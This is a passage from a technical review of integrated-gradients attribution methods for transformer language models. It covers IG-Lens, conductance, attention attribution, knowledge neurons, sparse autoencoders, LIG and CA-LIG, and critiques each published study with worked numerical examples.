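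Using probabilities instead of logits doesn't always make the scores more informative. Suppose only two tokens compete, and three layers each add 2 to the difference between their logits, taking it from −2 to 0, then to 2, then to 4. The probability of the favoured token rises from 0.12 to 0.50, then to 0.88, then to 0.98, so the layers get scores of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.10 for the same change in logits. When a prediction is already nearly certain, a layer gets a low score however much evidence it adds. IG-Lens shows when the probability rises, while direct logit attribution is better for comparing how far each layer moves the logits.

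IG-Lens doesn't account for later processing. In the two-block network, with the final state as the readout and a baseline of zero, it therefore gives the embedding, block 1 and block 2 scores of 1, 1 and 4, the same as their direct effects. Similarly, the score of 0.704 for "H" doesn't show whether layer 15 computed the answer or only moved it to the position where the readout could use it.

Integration over block switches includes later processing and still gives scores that add up to the change in probability, so IG-Lens doesn't have to ignore later processing just to make its scores add up. Nguyen argues that it does, because a method can't both measure total effects and give scores that add up to this change. That is true of removal effects, which generally don't add up, but not of every total effect. Nguyen is also wrong to recommend methods like direct logit attribution to readers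 who want total effects, because direct logit attribution measures direct effects, as IG-Lens does.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance method uses one baseline input for the whole network, and the scores within each full layer add up to the total change. Nguyen also wrongly claims that conductance gives each layer its own baseline and that its scores therefore don't add up to this total. Conductance differs from IG-Lens because it divides the change among the units of one layer rather than among layers. Adding the conductance totals of 12 layers would count the same change 12 times.

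Nguyen proposes two tests of IG-Lens but reports results for neither. The first checks whether the onset comes later for tokens that are harder to predict. The second, which Nguyen considers more important, checks whether ablating the onset layer lowers the token's probability more than ablating other layers. The Chinchilla results give reason to doubt that it will, because early layers in that model had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Removing an early layer could therefore do more damage than removing the layer where the answer first becomes readable. If the second test failed, it would show that the onset can't predict the damage from ablation, but the onset could still correctly identify where the prediction becomes readable.

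## Scoring tokens, attention heads, neurons or learned features

Layer integrated gradients and conductance give one score for every number in a layer. A single entry of a hidden state rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore add the scores up over larger units, such as token positions, or score other internal values, such as the neurons of an MLP block. For one layer of BERT-base and 20 tokens, the choices are:

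| Unit | Number of scores | What the unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | 20 | The whole hidden state at one position |
| Attention head at one position | 240 | The vector that one of the 12 heads adds there |
| Coordinate | 15,360 | One of the 768 entries of a hidden state |
| MLP neuron at one position | 61,440 | One of the 3,072 values inside the MLP block |
| Learned feature | Depends on the autoencoder | A direction that a separately trained network has learned |

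### Positions and coordinates

The score of a token position is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The individual scores depend on the axes used to describe the hidden state, but the sum does not. In the earlier example of a rotated residual stream, scores of 2 and 0 became 4 and −2, and their total stayed at 2.

Each small step of the path adds g · dh to the position's score, where g is the gradient and dh is the movement of the hidden state. If a matrix R converts the state to new coordinates, the movement becomes R dh and the gradient becomes (Rᵀ)⁻¹g. The two matrices cancel:

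(Rᵀ)⁻¹g · R dh = g · dh

This holds for any invertible matrix R, so stretching an axis doesn't matter either. It generally fails for a group that contains only some of a position's coordinates.

Some studies instead take the ℓ2 norm of the scores at a position, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm depends on the axes, rising from 2 to 4.47 in the rotation example. It also discards the signs of the scores and loses completeness.

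*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared the norm with the average for scoring BERT's input tokens from integrated gradients. The average ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. Removing the highest-scoring tokens from IMDB reviews lowered the predicted probability by 0.214 for the norm and 0.179 for the average. On a test of verb agreement, the falls were 0.315 and 0.317. The norm can therefore rank tokens well, but the ranking could change if someone rewrote the same model in rotated coordinates.

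### Attention heads and attention weights

An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, so the gradient with respect to each head's output equals the gradient with respect to the sum. A head's score is the dot product of the average gradient and the change in that head's output. The heads' scores add up to the block's score.

Attention attribution, which Hao, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2021), divides the score further, by pairs of positions. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight with which position i takes in information from position j. The method raises a layer's attention weights A together from zero to their actual values and gives each weight the score:

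aᵢⱼ × ∫₀¹ [∂F(αA) / ∂aᵢⱼ] dα

A large attribution score shows that the transfer of information affected the target score along this path, whereas a large attention weight doesn't show that the model used the information. The path is unnatural because a position's attention weights add up to α on it, but always add up to 1 in the real model.

Another difficulty is that if a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries (64 in BERT-base), infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

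An attention head can have the same score in two models that behave identically, while its pairs of positions have different scores. Suppose a head reads the values 1, 2 and 3 from three positions. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With a constant gradient of 1, the pairs' scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 with the first weights and 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 with the second. The head's score is the total, which is 2 in both cases.

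### Neurons before the down-projection

The second matrix multiplication in an MLP block is called the down-projection because it turns a long vector into a shorter one. In BERT-base, it turns the 3,072 activations produced by the nonlinear function into 768 outputs. An MLP neuron is one entry of the longer vector.

The activations have natural axes because the nonlinear function treats each one separately, while the outputs have none because they go straight into the residual stream. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so a network with rotated activations would compute something else.

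Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this is why circuits made of MLP activations need far fewer units than circuits made of MLP outputs.

The down-projection can also hide neurons that work against each other. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and adds (1, 1) to the output per unit of activation, while neuron B has an activation of 1 and adds (−1, 1). The output is (1, 3). With a gradient of (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, the scores are:

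| Unit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First output coordinate | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| Second output coordinate | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Neuron A | 2 × (3 + 1) | 8 |
| Neuron B | 1 × (−3 + 1) | −2 |

Both pairs add up to 6 because the down-projection is linear. But only the neuron scores show that B lowered the target score.

Natural axes don't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) cites earlier findings that the same neuron's activation can mean different things in different contexts.

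### Sparse autoencoders and their error term

Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide units with clearer meanings. Their encoder computes a long list of features f from a vector x inside the model:

f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

Training sets the matrix W and the constants b₁ and b₂ (some versions replace ReLU with another function). A decoder then multiplies each feature by a learned direction d and adds up the results to reproduce x. The copy is never perfect, so the full equation includes an error term e:

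x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b₃ + e

A feature's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average of g · d along the path. The error term is scored in the same way. Suppose x is (2, 1) and the gradient is constant at (2, 1), so x scores 5 relative to a baseline of zero. The autoencoder gives values of 1.5 for the direction (1, 0) and 1 for the direction (0, 1), with b₃ = 0. These two features score 3 and 1. The error is (0.5, 0) and scores the remaining 1, a fifth of the total.

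Arora and colleagues include the error term in a circuit as a separate unit if its score is high enough, following Marks and colleagues. This preserves completeness, but nobody can say what the error term means. If a circuit depends on it, the features explain only part of the behaviour.

Feature scores also depend on the autoencoder, since another one trained on the same layer may divide x differently. Arora and colleagues add that learned features can split or absorb one another, so they may have several meanings too. Studying a model throughout its training would take extra computation to fit new autoencoders. Using MLP neurons requires no autoencoder training and leaves no error term.

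### Why a position is not a token

A score for the fifth position in a late layer is not a score for the fifth token, because attention has moved information between positions. Suppose two tokens have the values 4 and 1, and attention adds the first value to the second position. The hidden states are then 4 and 5. If the output is the second state and the baseline is zero, the scores are:

| | First | Second | Total |
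|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Positions after attention | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The second row correctly shows where the information that the output uses is located. But anyone who read it as describing the tokens themselves would conclude that the first token had no effect, although it supplied four fifths of the output.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens. For each hidden state, they computed the gradients with respect to every input token and took the size of each token's gradients as a share of the total for all tokens. The token at the same position had these shares:

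| Layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An equal division among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so a position's own token still counts for much more than the average token. The measured shares come from plain gradients, which can miss influences that have levelled off. They also count many small influences in full, even if these would cancel out.

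Most hidden states can still be matched to their input token despite the mixing. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer states back into input embeddings, and the nearest token in the same text was the right one in 93% of cases. Picking one token out of about 58 candidates requires only a trace of it, so recovery can succeed even when the state also contains information from other tokens. A successful recovery doesn't justify treating the position's score as the token's score.

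A single layer may mix information between positions much less than its attention weights suggest. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the share of each position's new vector that comes from other positions. The share was 84% to 97% with attention alone. It fell to between 16% and 19% on average when the analysis also included normalization and the residual connection, which carries the old vector past the block. With these included, the share was 37% in BERT-tiny, which has few layers, and 15% in BERT-large.

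Even modest mixing accumulates over many layers. If a position kept 81% to 84% of its content in each of 12 layers and regained none of what it lost, 8% to 12% would remain at the end. This is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found, but the match may be a coincidence because the two measures give very different results for the first layer.

Scoring tokens requires tracing the mixing of information between positions back to the input. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduced ALTI, which estimates how much each position contributes to every other position in a layer and combines these estimates over all layers. The paper tested ALTI on three models and four datasets. Removing the tokens with the highest ALTI scores lowered the predicted probability by 58% more, on average, than removing those with the highest integrated gradients scores (using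 the norm).

The quality of the estimates matters. On short movie reviews, BERT's predicted probability fell by 0.317 with ALTI but by 0.074 with attention rollout, an older method that combines raw attention weights across layers. However, ALTI leaves out the classifier at the end of the model, so it gives the same scores for every class.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to single neurons in BERT-base to find those that express facts. They took the idea from attention attribution. For example, when the prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, the target score is the probability of "Dublin". They scored only the MLP neurons at the position of the blank.

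Let w be a neuron's actual activation and P(αw) the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value αw. The score is:

w × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw) / ∂w] dα

The calculation raises the neuron from 0 to w in 20 steps. The formula moves one neuron at a time, like the one Arora and colleagues give for IG-activations. Moving every neuron this way would take more than 6.6 million runs for a fact with nine prompts. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds, so they almost certainly moved all the neurons in a layer together, which would make their method layer integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

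They then selected neurons in four steps:

1. Express the same fact in several prompts with different wording.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Of these, keep the neurons that more than 70% of the prompts share.
4. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of 5 points until the facts of each relation, such as "capital of", have two to five neurons on average.

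The third step is supposed to remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar. Across 27,738 facts, the procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

Most of the neurons were in the top layers. This may be partly because the study covers only the position of the blank. Few attention layers come before an early layer, so little information about Ireland may have reached the blank by then, and the method can't find neurons that process "Ireland" at its own position. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) instead searched for neurons that respond to one person or thing across different questions about it. It often found a few such neurons in early layers, though not for every person or thing.

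Dai and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero or doubling them. For comparison, they selected other neurons by activation alone. The probability of the right answer changed on average by:

| Neurons selected by | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 29.03% would take a probability of 60% to about 43%. The difference between the methods is large, but activation is a weak baseline because it often selects the same neurons for unrelated facts. On average, 1.92 of the roughly 4 neurons it selects are shared. A comparison with gradient × activation would have better shown whether the integration was necessary.

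Dai and colleagues also changed the weights of about four neurons per fact to replace the model's answer with a new one. The model's top prediction changed in 48.5% of cases and became the new answer in 34.4%. When they changed random neurons instead, the figures were 4.7% and 0%.

### Do these neurons store facts?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same search to look for neurons tied to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to match a noun. One neuron in the eleventh layer had high scores for "this" and "that", and one in the tenth had high scores for "these" and "those". The search selected the tenth-layer neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Like the neurons found for facts, these grammar neurons were in the top layers, so a neuron's layer doesn't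 show whether it is tied to facts or to grammar.

Dai and colleagues expected the method to work for other kinds of knowledge, so finding grammar neurons doesn't by itself count against it. A bigger problem is that setting the plural neuron to zero made "scattered" less likely, along with plural words such as "several". "Scattered" is also correct with singular nouns and is only more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture which words tend to occur together, not rules or facts.

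They also found that suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These figures are compatible with the 29% fall that Dai and colleagues measured, because an answer can lose much of its probability and still be the most likely one. The neurons therefore influence the answer, but the rest of the model usually determines it.

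Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, defend a weaker version of the theory. They selected neurons separately for each wording of a fact and counted how many were selected for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, three selection methods all classed 77% of the facts as lacking consistent neurons. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7b and 42% for GPT-2. With a different threshold, the figures for the three models were 70%, 70% and 53%, respectively.

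Dai and colleagues could easily miss this inconsistency, because their third step discards the neurons that differ between prompts. But part of the inconsistency may come from errors in the scores. All three selection methods build on integrated gradients, so they could share an error even though they agree.

Chen and colleagues also erased the selected neurons' weights in LLaMA3-8b. Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had an effect score of 0.04 out of 1 on other wordings, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons often belong to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects the neurons for each question. Weakening the strongest attention scores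 did lower the activations of the question's own neurons, while other neurons changed little.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reports the opposite result from Dai and colleagues. In the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small, setting the 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Many of the same neurons had high scores for nearly all the facts. Balogh argues that these neurons steer the prediction towards common words such as "the", and that a high integrated gradients score shows that a neuron influences the prediction, not that it stores the fact.

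This is weak evidence against the original study. Balogh used only 20 prompts and one layer of a different model, and took the top 20 neurons for each prompt without the filter for shared neurons. If the ranking used absolute scores, it would also include neurons with negative scores, and removing those should raise the probability. But the distinction between influence and storage is sound, because an attribution measures only a neuron's effect on the target score.

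Some of the difficulty may come from using neurons as the unit. *The Knowledge Microscope* compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features for erasing private information from language models. Erasure through features scored about 0.7 for generalization, compared with about 0.2 through neurons.

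## Tracing tokens through attention, MLPs and successive layers

Because attention mixes positions, scoring the original tokens requires tracing how each layer builds its output from its input states. Two methods from 2026 use integrated gradients for this. LIG measures how much each position contributes to the others within one layer, without using the model's prediction. CA-LIG scores the positions at every layer for a chosen class, then combines the scores across layers.

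### The length of a change as the target score

Integrated gradients explains a single number, but a layer's output at one position is a vector. Suzuki and colleagues therefore use the length of the vector's change from its baseline value as the target score for LIG. If u(α) is the output at point α of the path, the target score is:

‖u(α) − u(0)‖

The double bars stand for the vector's length, or ℓ2 norm. The target score is 0 at the baseline, so the contributions of all the input tokens add up to the full length of the change.

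Suppose token A moves the output by (3, 0) and token B moves it by (0, 4), both at a constant rate. Together they move the output by (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Each token's score is the part of its movement that points in the direction of the total movement. This gives 9/5 = 1.8 for A and 16/5 = 3.2 for B. LIG then divides the scores by the total length, so A has a share of 0.36 and B a share of 0.64. A token that pushes the output against the overall change gets a negative share.

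The shares depend on how the model scales its coordinates. If the first coordinate were twice as large, A would move the output by (6, 0), and its share would rise to 0.69. Rotating the coordinates does not change the shares, because rotation preserves lengths.

More importantly, the target score has no connection to the model's prediction. If the later layers ignore the second coordinate, B still gets the larger share even though it has no effect on the prediction. LIG can therefore show where a layer's new state comes from, but not which layers drive a decision.

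### The attention step

Suzuki and colleagues split each layer of BERT-base into an attention step and an MLP step. In the attention step, each of the 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers at every position. LIG moves the states of all the input tokens together from a baseline to their actual values and recomputes the attention weights at every point along the way. A token's score can therefore reflect both the information it supplies and its effect on the attention weights.

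One baseline sets every state to zero. The other, the input-token baseline, gives every position the state of the token whose output LIG is explaining. All positions then supply the same vector, so the head returns that vector regardless of its attention weights. The change from this baseline shows how far the other tokens move the head's output from what that token would have produced alone.

A one-number example shows how the two baselines differ. Suppose a head gives fixed weights of ½ to the token's own value, 1, and to another token's value, 5, so the output is 3. With a baseline of zero, the token itself contributes 0.5 and the other token 2.5, or 17% and 83% of the output. With the input-token baseline, both values start at 1, so the output rises from 1 to 3 and the other token accounts for the whole change of 2. The token itself always scores zero with this baseline because its state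 doesn't change.

Suzuki and colleagues propose two ways to fill in the missing score. The first takes the token's score from the zero baseline and scales it by the ratio between the other tokens' totals under the two baselines, which here gives 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4. They then rescale all scores to restore the correct total, leaving 0.33 for the token itself and 1.67 for the other. The token's share is 17%, which always matches its share under the zero baseline. The input-token baseline therefore only determines how the rest is divided among the other tokens.

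The second way sets the token's own share to its attention weight, 50% in the example. The choice matters a great deal, but Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical result that singles out either option.

### The MLP step and the composition over heads

The second step combines the heads' outputs, adds the state that bypassed attention, normalizes the sum, runs the MLP block, adds its output, and normalizes again. LIG moves the outputs of the 12 heads from a baseline to their actual values and measures how much each head contributes to the change in the next hidden state. The gradients pass through both normalizations, including their divisors. Since the last normalization gives all states a similar length, the target score here mainly measures how much the state's direction has changed.

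LIG can again use zero as the baseline for the heads' outputs. It can instead use the heads' outputs at the start of the input-token path, so that both steps measure change from the same reference.

LIG then combines the two steps. The share of input token i in a new state is:

Σ (share of token i in head h) × (share of head h in the new state), summed over all heads h

For example, suppose token A has a share of 0.8 in one head and 0.1 in another, and these heads have shares of 0.25 and 0.75 in the new state. Token A's share in the new state is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275. The shares of all tokens still add up to 1.

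Multiplying shares loses information about which coordinates each token contributed to. In the earlier example, tokens A and B had shares of 0.36 and 0.64 in an output of (3, 4). If the MLP step uses only the first coordinate, the head's whole effect comes from A, but multiplying the shares still gives A only 0.36 of it. Conductance avoids this error because the chain rule multiplies gradients coordinate by coordinate before adding them up.

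### How well the two steps match the whole layer

To measure the error, Suzuki and colleagues also integrated through each whole layer at once, without splitting it. They used 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. For every sentence, layer and output token, they computed the distance between the composed shares and the whole-layer shares. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and two lists that put everything on different tokens are 1.41 apart. The best combinations for each whole-layer baseline had these averages:

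| Whole-layer baseline | Attention baseline | MLP-step baseline | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | Input token | Zero | 0.214 |
| Input token | Input token | Start of the input-token path | 0.214 |
| Zero | Input token, own share filled in | Zero | 0.769 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
| Input token, own share filled in | Input token, own share filled in | Zero | 0.784 |

Moving 15% of the total share from one token to another gives a mismatch of 0.214, and moving 54% gives 0.77. Switching between the two MLP-step baselines changed the mismatch by about 0.001 at most, so the attention baseline matters much more.

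Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing values across whole-layer baselines, because each baseline changes the shares that the composition has to match. Their formulas suggest that the gap is large because the composed shares leave out the copy of the token's own state that bypasses attention. LIG keeps that copy fixed in the MLP step, so the composed shares include only what reaches the new state through the attention heads. Integration through the whole layer also includes the copy.

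With the input-token baseline this makes no difference, because the token's own state doesn't change and scores zero on both sides. With a zero baseline, the copy gives the token a large share in its own new state. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, including the bypass and normalization raised a position's share in its own new vector from at most 16% to more than 80% on average. That measure isn't the same as LIG's, but a gap this large for one token would be enough to produce a mismatch near 0.77. The high values therefore probably come from the comparison, not the zero baseline. Treating the bypass as a thirteenth route alongside the 12 heads would test this.

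It is also hard to say how good a mismatch of 0.214 is, because Suzuki and colleagues don't report the mismatch for a simple alternative, such as equal shares for all tokens or the raw attention weights. Both sides of the comparison are integrated gradients scores, so agreement between them shows that the split is consistent but doesn't show that it is faithful. The test also doesn't replace any state to see what changes.

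LIG's account of how contributions change with depth is based on a single sentence about a firm's falling revenue. In a plot of the whole-layer shares with a zero baseline, the first layer's contributions came mostly from the token itself and its neighbours. Around the fifth layer, contributions to "The firm's drop in net" came increasingly from the distant phrase "a decline of 19%". In the last three layers, the contributions spread more evenly over the sentence. Suzuki and colleagues say this reading is qualitative and that they haven't quantified it. The plot shows contributions from positions in the previous layer, so an even spread in late layers doesn't mean that the original words contribute equally.

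### Earlier work inside the MLP block

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients between sets of token states to follow each token's contribution through a layer's MLP block, which they call the feed-forward block. Suzuki and colleagues describe the method as new and don't cite this earlier paper.

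After attention, the state at a position is a sum of parts from different tokens. An MLP block can't move information between positions, but it can still change the tokens' shares of that sum by enlarging one part and shrinking another.

Most of a layer is easy to split into such parts. With the attention weights fixed at their actual values, attention is a weighted sum. With the divisor fixed, normalization is linear too. Only the nonlinear function g inside the MLP block resists, because g of a sum isn't the sum of the g's. Kobayashi and colleagues apply integrated gradients at exactly this point, separately for every neuron. If the neuron's input is x = x₁ + x₂ + …, with one part per token, and the baseline is zero, the score of part j is:

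xⱼ × ∫₀¹ g′(αx) dα = xⱼ × g(x)/x

The right-hand side follows because g(0) = 0 for the usual choices of g. Each token gets a share of the neuron's output proportional to its share of the input, so this use of integrated gradients needs no intermediate steps.

If one token contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1, the input and output are both 2, and the tokens score 3 and −1. If the second token contributes −4 instead, the input is −1, the output is 0, and both tokens score 0. But without the second token the output would be 3, so the method misses tokens that keep a neuron switched off.

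Multiplying the neurons' scores by the block's second matrix gives a vector for each token, and its length is the token's contribution. These lengths don't add up to the length of the total. For example, movements of (3, 0) and (0, 4) have lengths of 3 and 4, but their total has a length of 5, which LIG splits into 1.8 and 3.2. The lengths also don't reflect whether movements oppose each other. Movements of (5, 0) and (−4, 0) have lengths of 5 and 4, although they nearly cancel. The method avoids LIG's error of multiplying shares because it keeps a full vector per token until the end of the layer, but it gives tokens no credit for changing the attention weights.

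### What the MLP blocks change

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to 11 models of the BERT and RoBERTa families and to two small models that generate text, GPT-2 and OPT. They computed a table of token-to-token contributions before and after each component, using 992 Wikipedia texts and 872 movie-review sentences. Their measure of change is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables, so 0 means that the component left the ranking of contributions intact. The averages over all layers on Wikipedia were:

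| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| MLP, ignoring 1% of the coordinates | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The MLP blocks with the largest effects were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base, but in the early layers of GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open.

The residual connection and the normalization after it undo much of this change. In most layers, the state that bypasses the MLP block has more than twice the norm of the block's output, so adding the two largely restores the old contributions. Normalization then removes more of the change. The MLP outputs contain a few coordinates with very large values, and the normalization's learned scale tends to shrink exactly those. Leaving out the 1% of coordinates that it shrinks most, about eight of 768, accounts for the low values in the last row of the table.

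As a result, a handful of coordinates can determine which token seems to contribute most under any measure based on length, including LIG. LIG is probably less affected in BERT, because its target score comes after the normalization that shrinks these coordinates. In GPT-2, the residual stream keeps its large coordinates, so the same target score could mostly reflect them.

Kobayashi and colleagues also looked at which pairs of tokens the MLP blocks strengthen. Among the strongest pairs in the first layers were "soap" and "opera" in BERT and the two pieces of "beginning" in GPT-2. In the third layer of GPT-2, "rather" gained weight in the state for "than". For the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a blank, the MLP block in BERT's last layer raised the contribution of "Tokyo" to the blank. Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern, since it correlated with the strengthening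 at only 0.06 to 0.14. The types assigned to the pairs are less certain, because one researcher labelled the top 50 pairs of each layer by hand.

The study covers 13 models, compared with one for LIG, and uses hundreds of texts for its findings on depth. But it shares LIG's main limitation of measuring contributions to hidden states rather than to the prediction, and it doesn't test whether the changes it finds affect the model's output.

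### How CA-LIG combines the layers

CA-LIG starts from the prediction instead. Mersha and Kalita posted the paper on 18 February 2026, but PulseAugur's *New CA-LIG framework enhances Transformer model explainability* lists a second version, so some details may have changed. They use LIG to mean ordinary layer integrated gradients, not the method of Suzuki and colleagues.

The first version computes the scores in five steps:

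1. Apply layer integrated gradients to the score of the chosen class at every layer, and add up the coordinates to get one score per position.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight in every head.
3. Multiply each of these gradients by the normalized score of the position that the weight reads from.
4. Average over the heads and add 1 to each position's entry for itself, which stands for the bypass.
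5. Scale each row of the resulting table, and multiply the tables of all layers together.

(The paper doesn't spell out which position's score enters step 3, but this is how standard software would align the numbers.) For layer b, with position scores R, attention gradients ∇A and the identity matrix I, steps 3 and 4 give:

Ā(b) = average over heads of [λ × ∇A × N(R) + (1 − λ) × N(R)] + I

N normalizes the scores, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the attention gradients. The last step multiplies the tables to trace how information flows through the layers.

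The final scores don't add up to the change in the prediction. Mersha and Kalita call their attributions "relevance-conserving", but normalizing each layer's scores discards their total, and multiplying them by gradients changes it again. In their comparison table, they claim only approximate conservation. They also describe two different normalizations, one that scales by the smallest and largest scores and one that divides by the sum of absolute values.

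Another problem with the formula is that it contains the gradient for each attention weight but not the weight itself. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 5 and another is 0.9 with a gradient of 1. If both read from equally relevant positions, CA-LIG scores the first connection five times higher, although almost no information passes through it. Multiplying weight and gradient, as attention attribution does, gives 0.005 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

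Multiplying the score by the gradient can also give the wrong sign. Suppose a word is evidence against the chosen class. Its position has a negative score, say −0.5, and increasing the attention to it lowers the class score, say with a gradient of −2. The product is +1, so the word appears to support the class. The second term of the formula would keep the negative sign, but Mersha and Kalita set λ to 1 in all their experiments, which removes that term. They describe this setting as a balance between the two signals and report no results for any other value.

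The printed order of the multiplication is also a problem. The paper multiplies the tables from the first layer to the last, and each row lists what one position receives. Suppose position 2 reads from position 3 in the first layer, and position 1 reads from position 2 in the second. Information then travels from position 3 to position 1, but the product includes this path only if the second layer's table comes first. In the printed order, the entry for position 3 in the row for position 1 is zero. The code may use the correct order and treat the signs differently, but Mersha and Kalita say they will release it only once a journal accepts the paper.

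Even with these points corrected, the product would still be a heuristic. The chain rule multiplies each layer's local effect on the next and includes the effect on the class score only once, at the end. In CA-LIG, the gradients at each layer already include the effects of all later layers, so multiplying them across 12 layers counts those effects many times.

### The image and text tests

CA-LIG is a heuristic, so experiments are needed to show whether it works well. Mersha and Kalita applied it to BERT on movie reviews and newsgroup posts, to two multilingual models on Amharic hate speech, and to a vision transformer on photographs. They report faithfulness scores only for the photographs.

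The vision model divides each image into 196 patches. In the insertion test, the researchers started from a blurred image and restored the highest-scoring patches first, 5% at a time. In the deletion test, they removed patches from the original image in the same order. Each result is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so a good method has a high insertion score and a low deletion score:

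| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| LRP-ε | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| Integrated gradients for the input | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| LRP with attention gradients | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

Grad-CAM weights a layer's activations by their gradients. LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network by fixed rules.

CA-LIG has the best score in both tests, with a large lead over integrated gradients for the input. LRP with attention gradients, which involves no integration, achieves about two thirds of that gain in insertion and five sixths in deletion. This suggests that the attention gradients contribute more to CA-LIG's lead than integrating at every layer does, though the comparison is rough because the two methods differ in several ways.

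The differences between CA-LIG and this closest rival are 0.050 and 0.022. Mersha and Kalita repeated their experiments ten times, but the table gives a single figure for each method and no spread, so it isn't clear how reliable these differences are. The tests also evaluate only the final map over the patches, not whether the scores at any particular layer are right.

For text, the main measure is token-F1 on a set of movie reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the verdict. Token-F1 compares these passages with the tokens a method scores highest. Suppose people marked 20 tokens in a review, and the method's top ten include eight of them. Its precision is 80% (eight of its ten tokens were marked), and its recall is 40% (it found eight of the 20 marked tokens). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53.

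Mersha and Kalita varied the share of tokens selected from 5% to 50%, and CA-LIG did better than the older methods throughout. They graph the results without giving the values. The results show that CA-LIG's explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

The claim that CA-LIG gives "more faithful attributions" across all tasks and architectures therefore goes beyond the evidence. The paper reports no test that removes words from a text and measures the effect on the prediction.

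The discussion of examples has the same weakness. For the review "This movie was absolutely amazing", Mersha and Kalita criticize integrated gradients for giving too much weight to the special first token, whose final state is the input to BERT's classifier. CA-LIG instead gives more weight to "absolutely" and "amazing", which looks more sensible to a reader. But the model may well depend on the first token's embedding, and only an ablation could show whether it does.

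### Whether all the layers are necessary

CA-LIG takes much more computation than integrating at one layer, so it should do better than a version that uses only one. Mersha and Kalita define such a version, CA-IG, which applies the same combination of relevance and attention gradients to the last layer alone. CA-IG also does better than the older methods in the token-F1 graph, so beating them doesn't require all the layers. The paper gives no figures for the difference between the two versions, its image tests don't include CA-IG, and none of its faithfulness results isolates the gain from using every layer.

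The experiments also don't separate the effect of attention gradients from that of layer integrated gradients. That would require running the rollout with each one but without the other. Setting λ to 0 would remove the attention gradients and keep the layer integrated gradients, with no extra effort.

The definition of the last-layer version is also unclear. According to the paper, it uses the final layer's output. But BERT's classifier uses only the first position of that output, so layer integrated gradients would give every word a score of zero. The example shows high scores for "absolutely" and "amazing", so the calculation presumably uses the last layer's input instead.

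### A profile of twelve layers from one review

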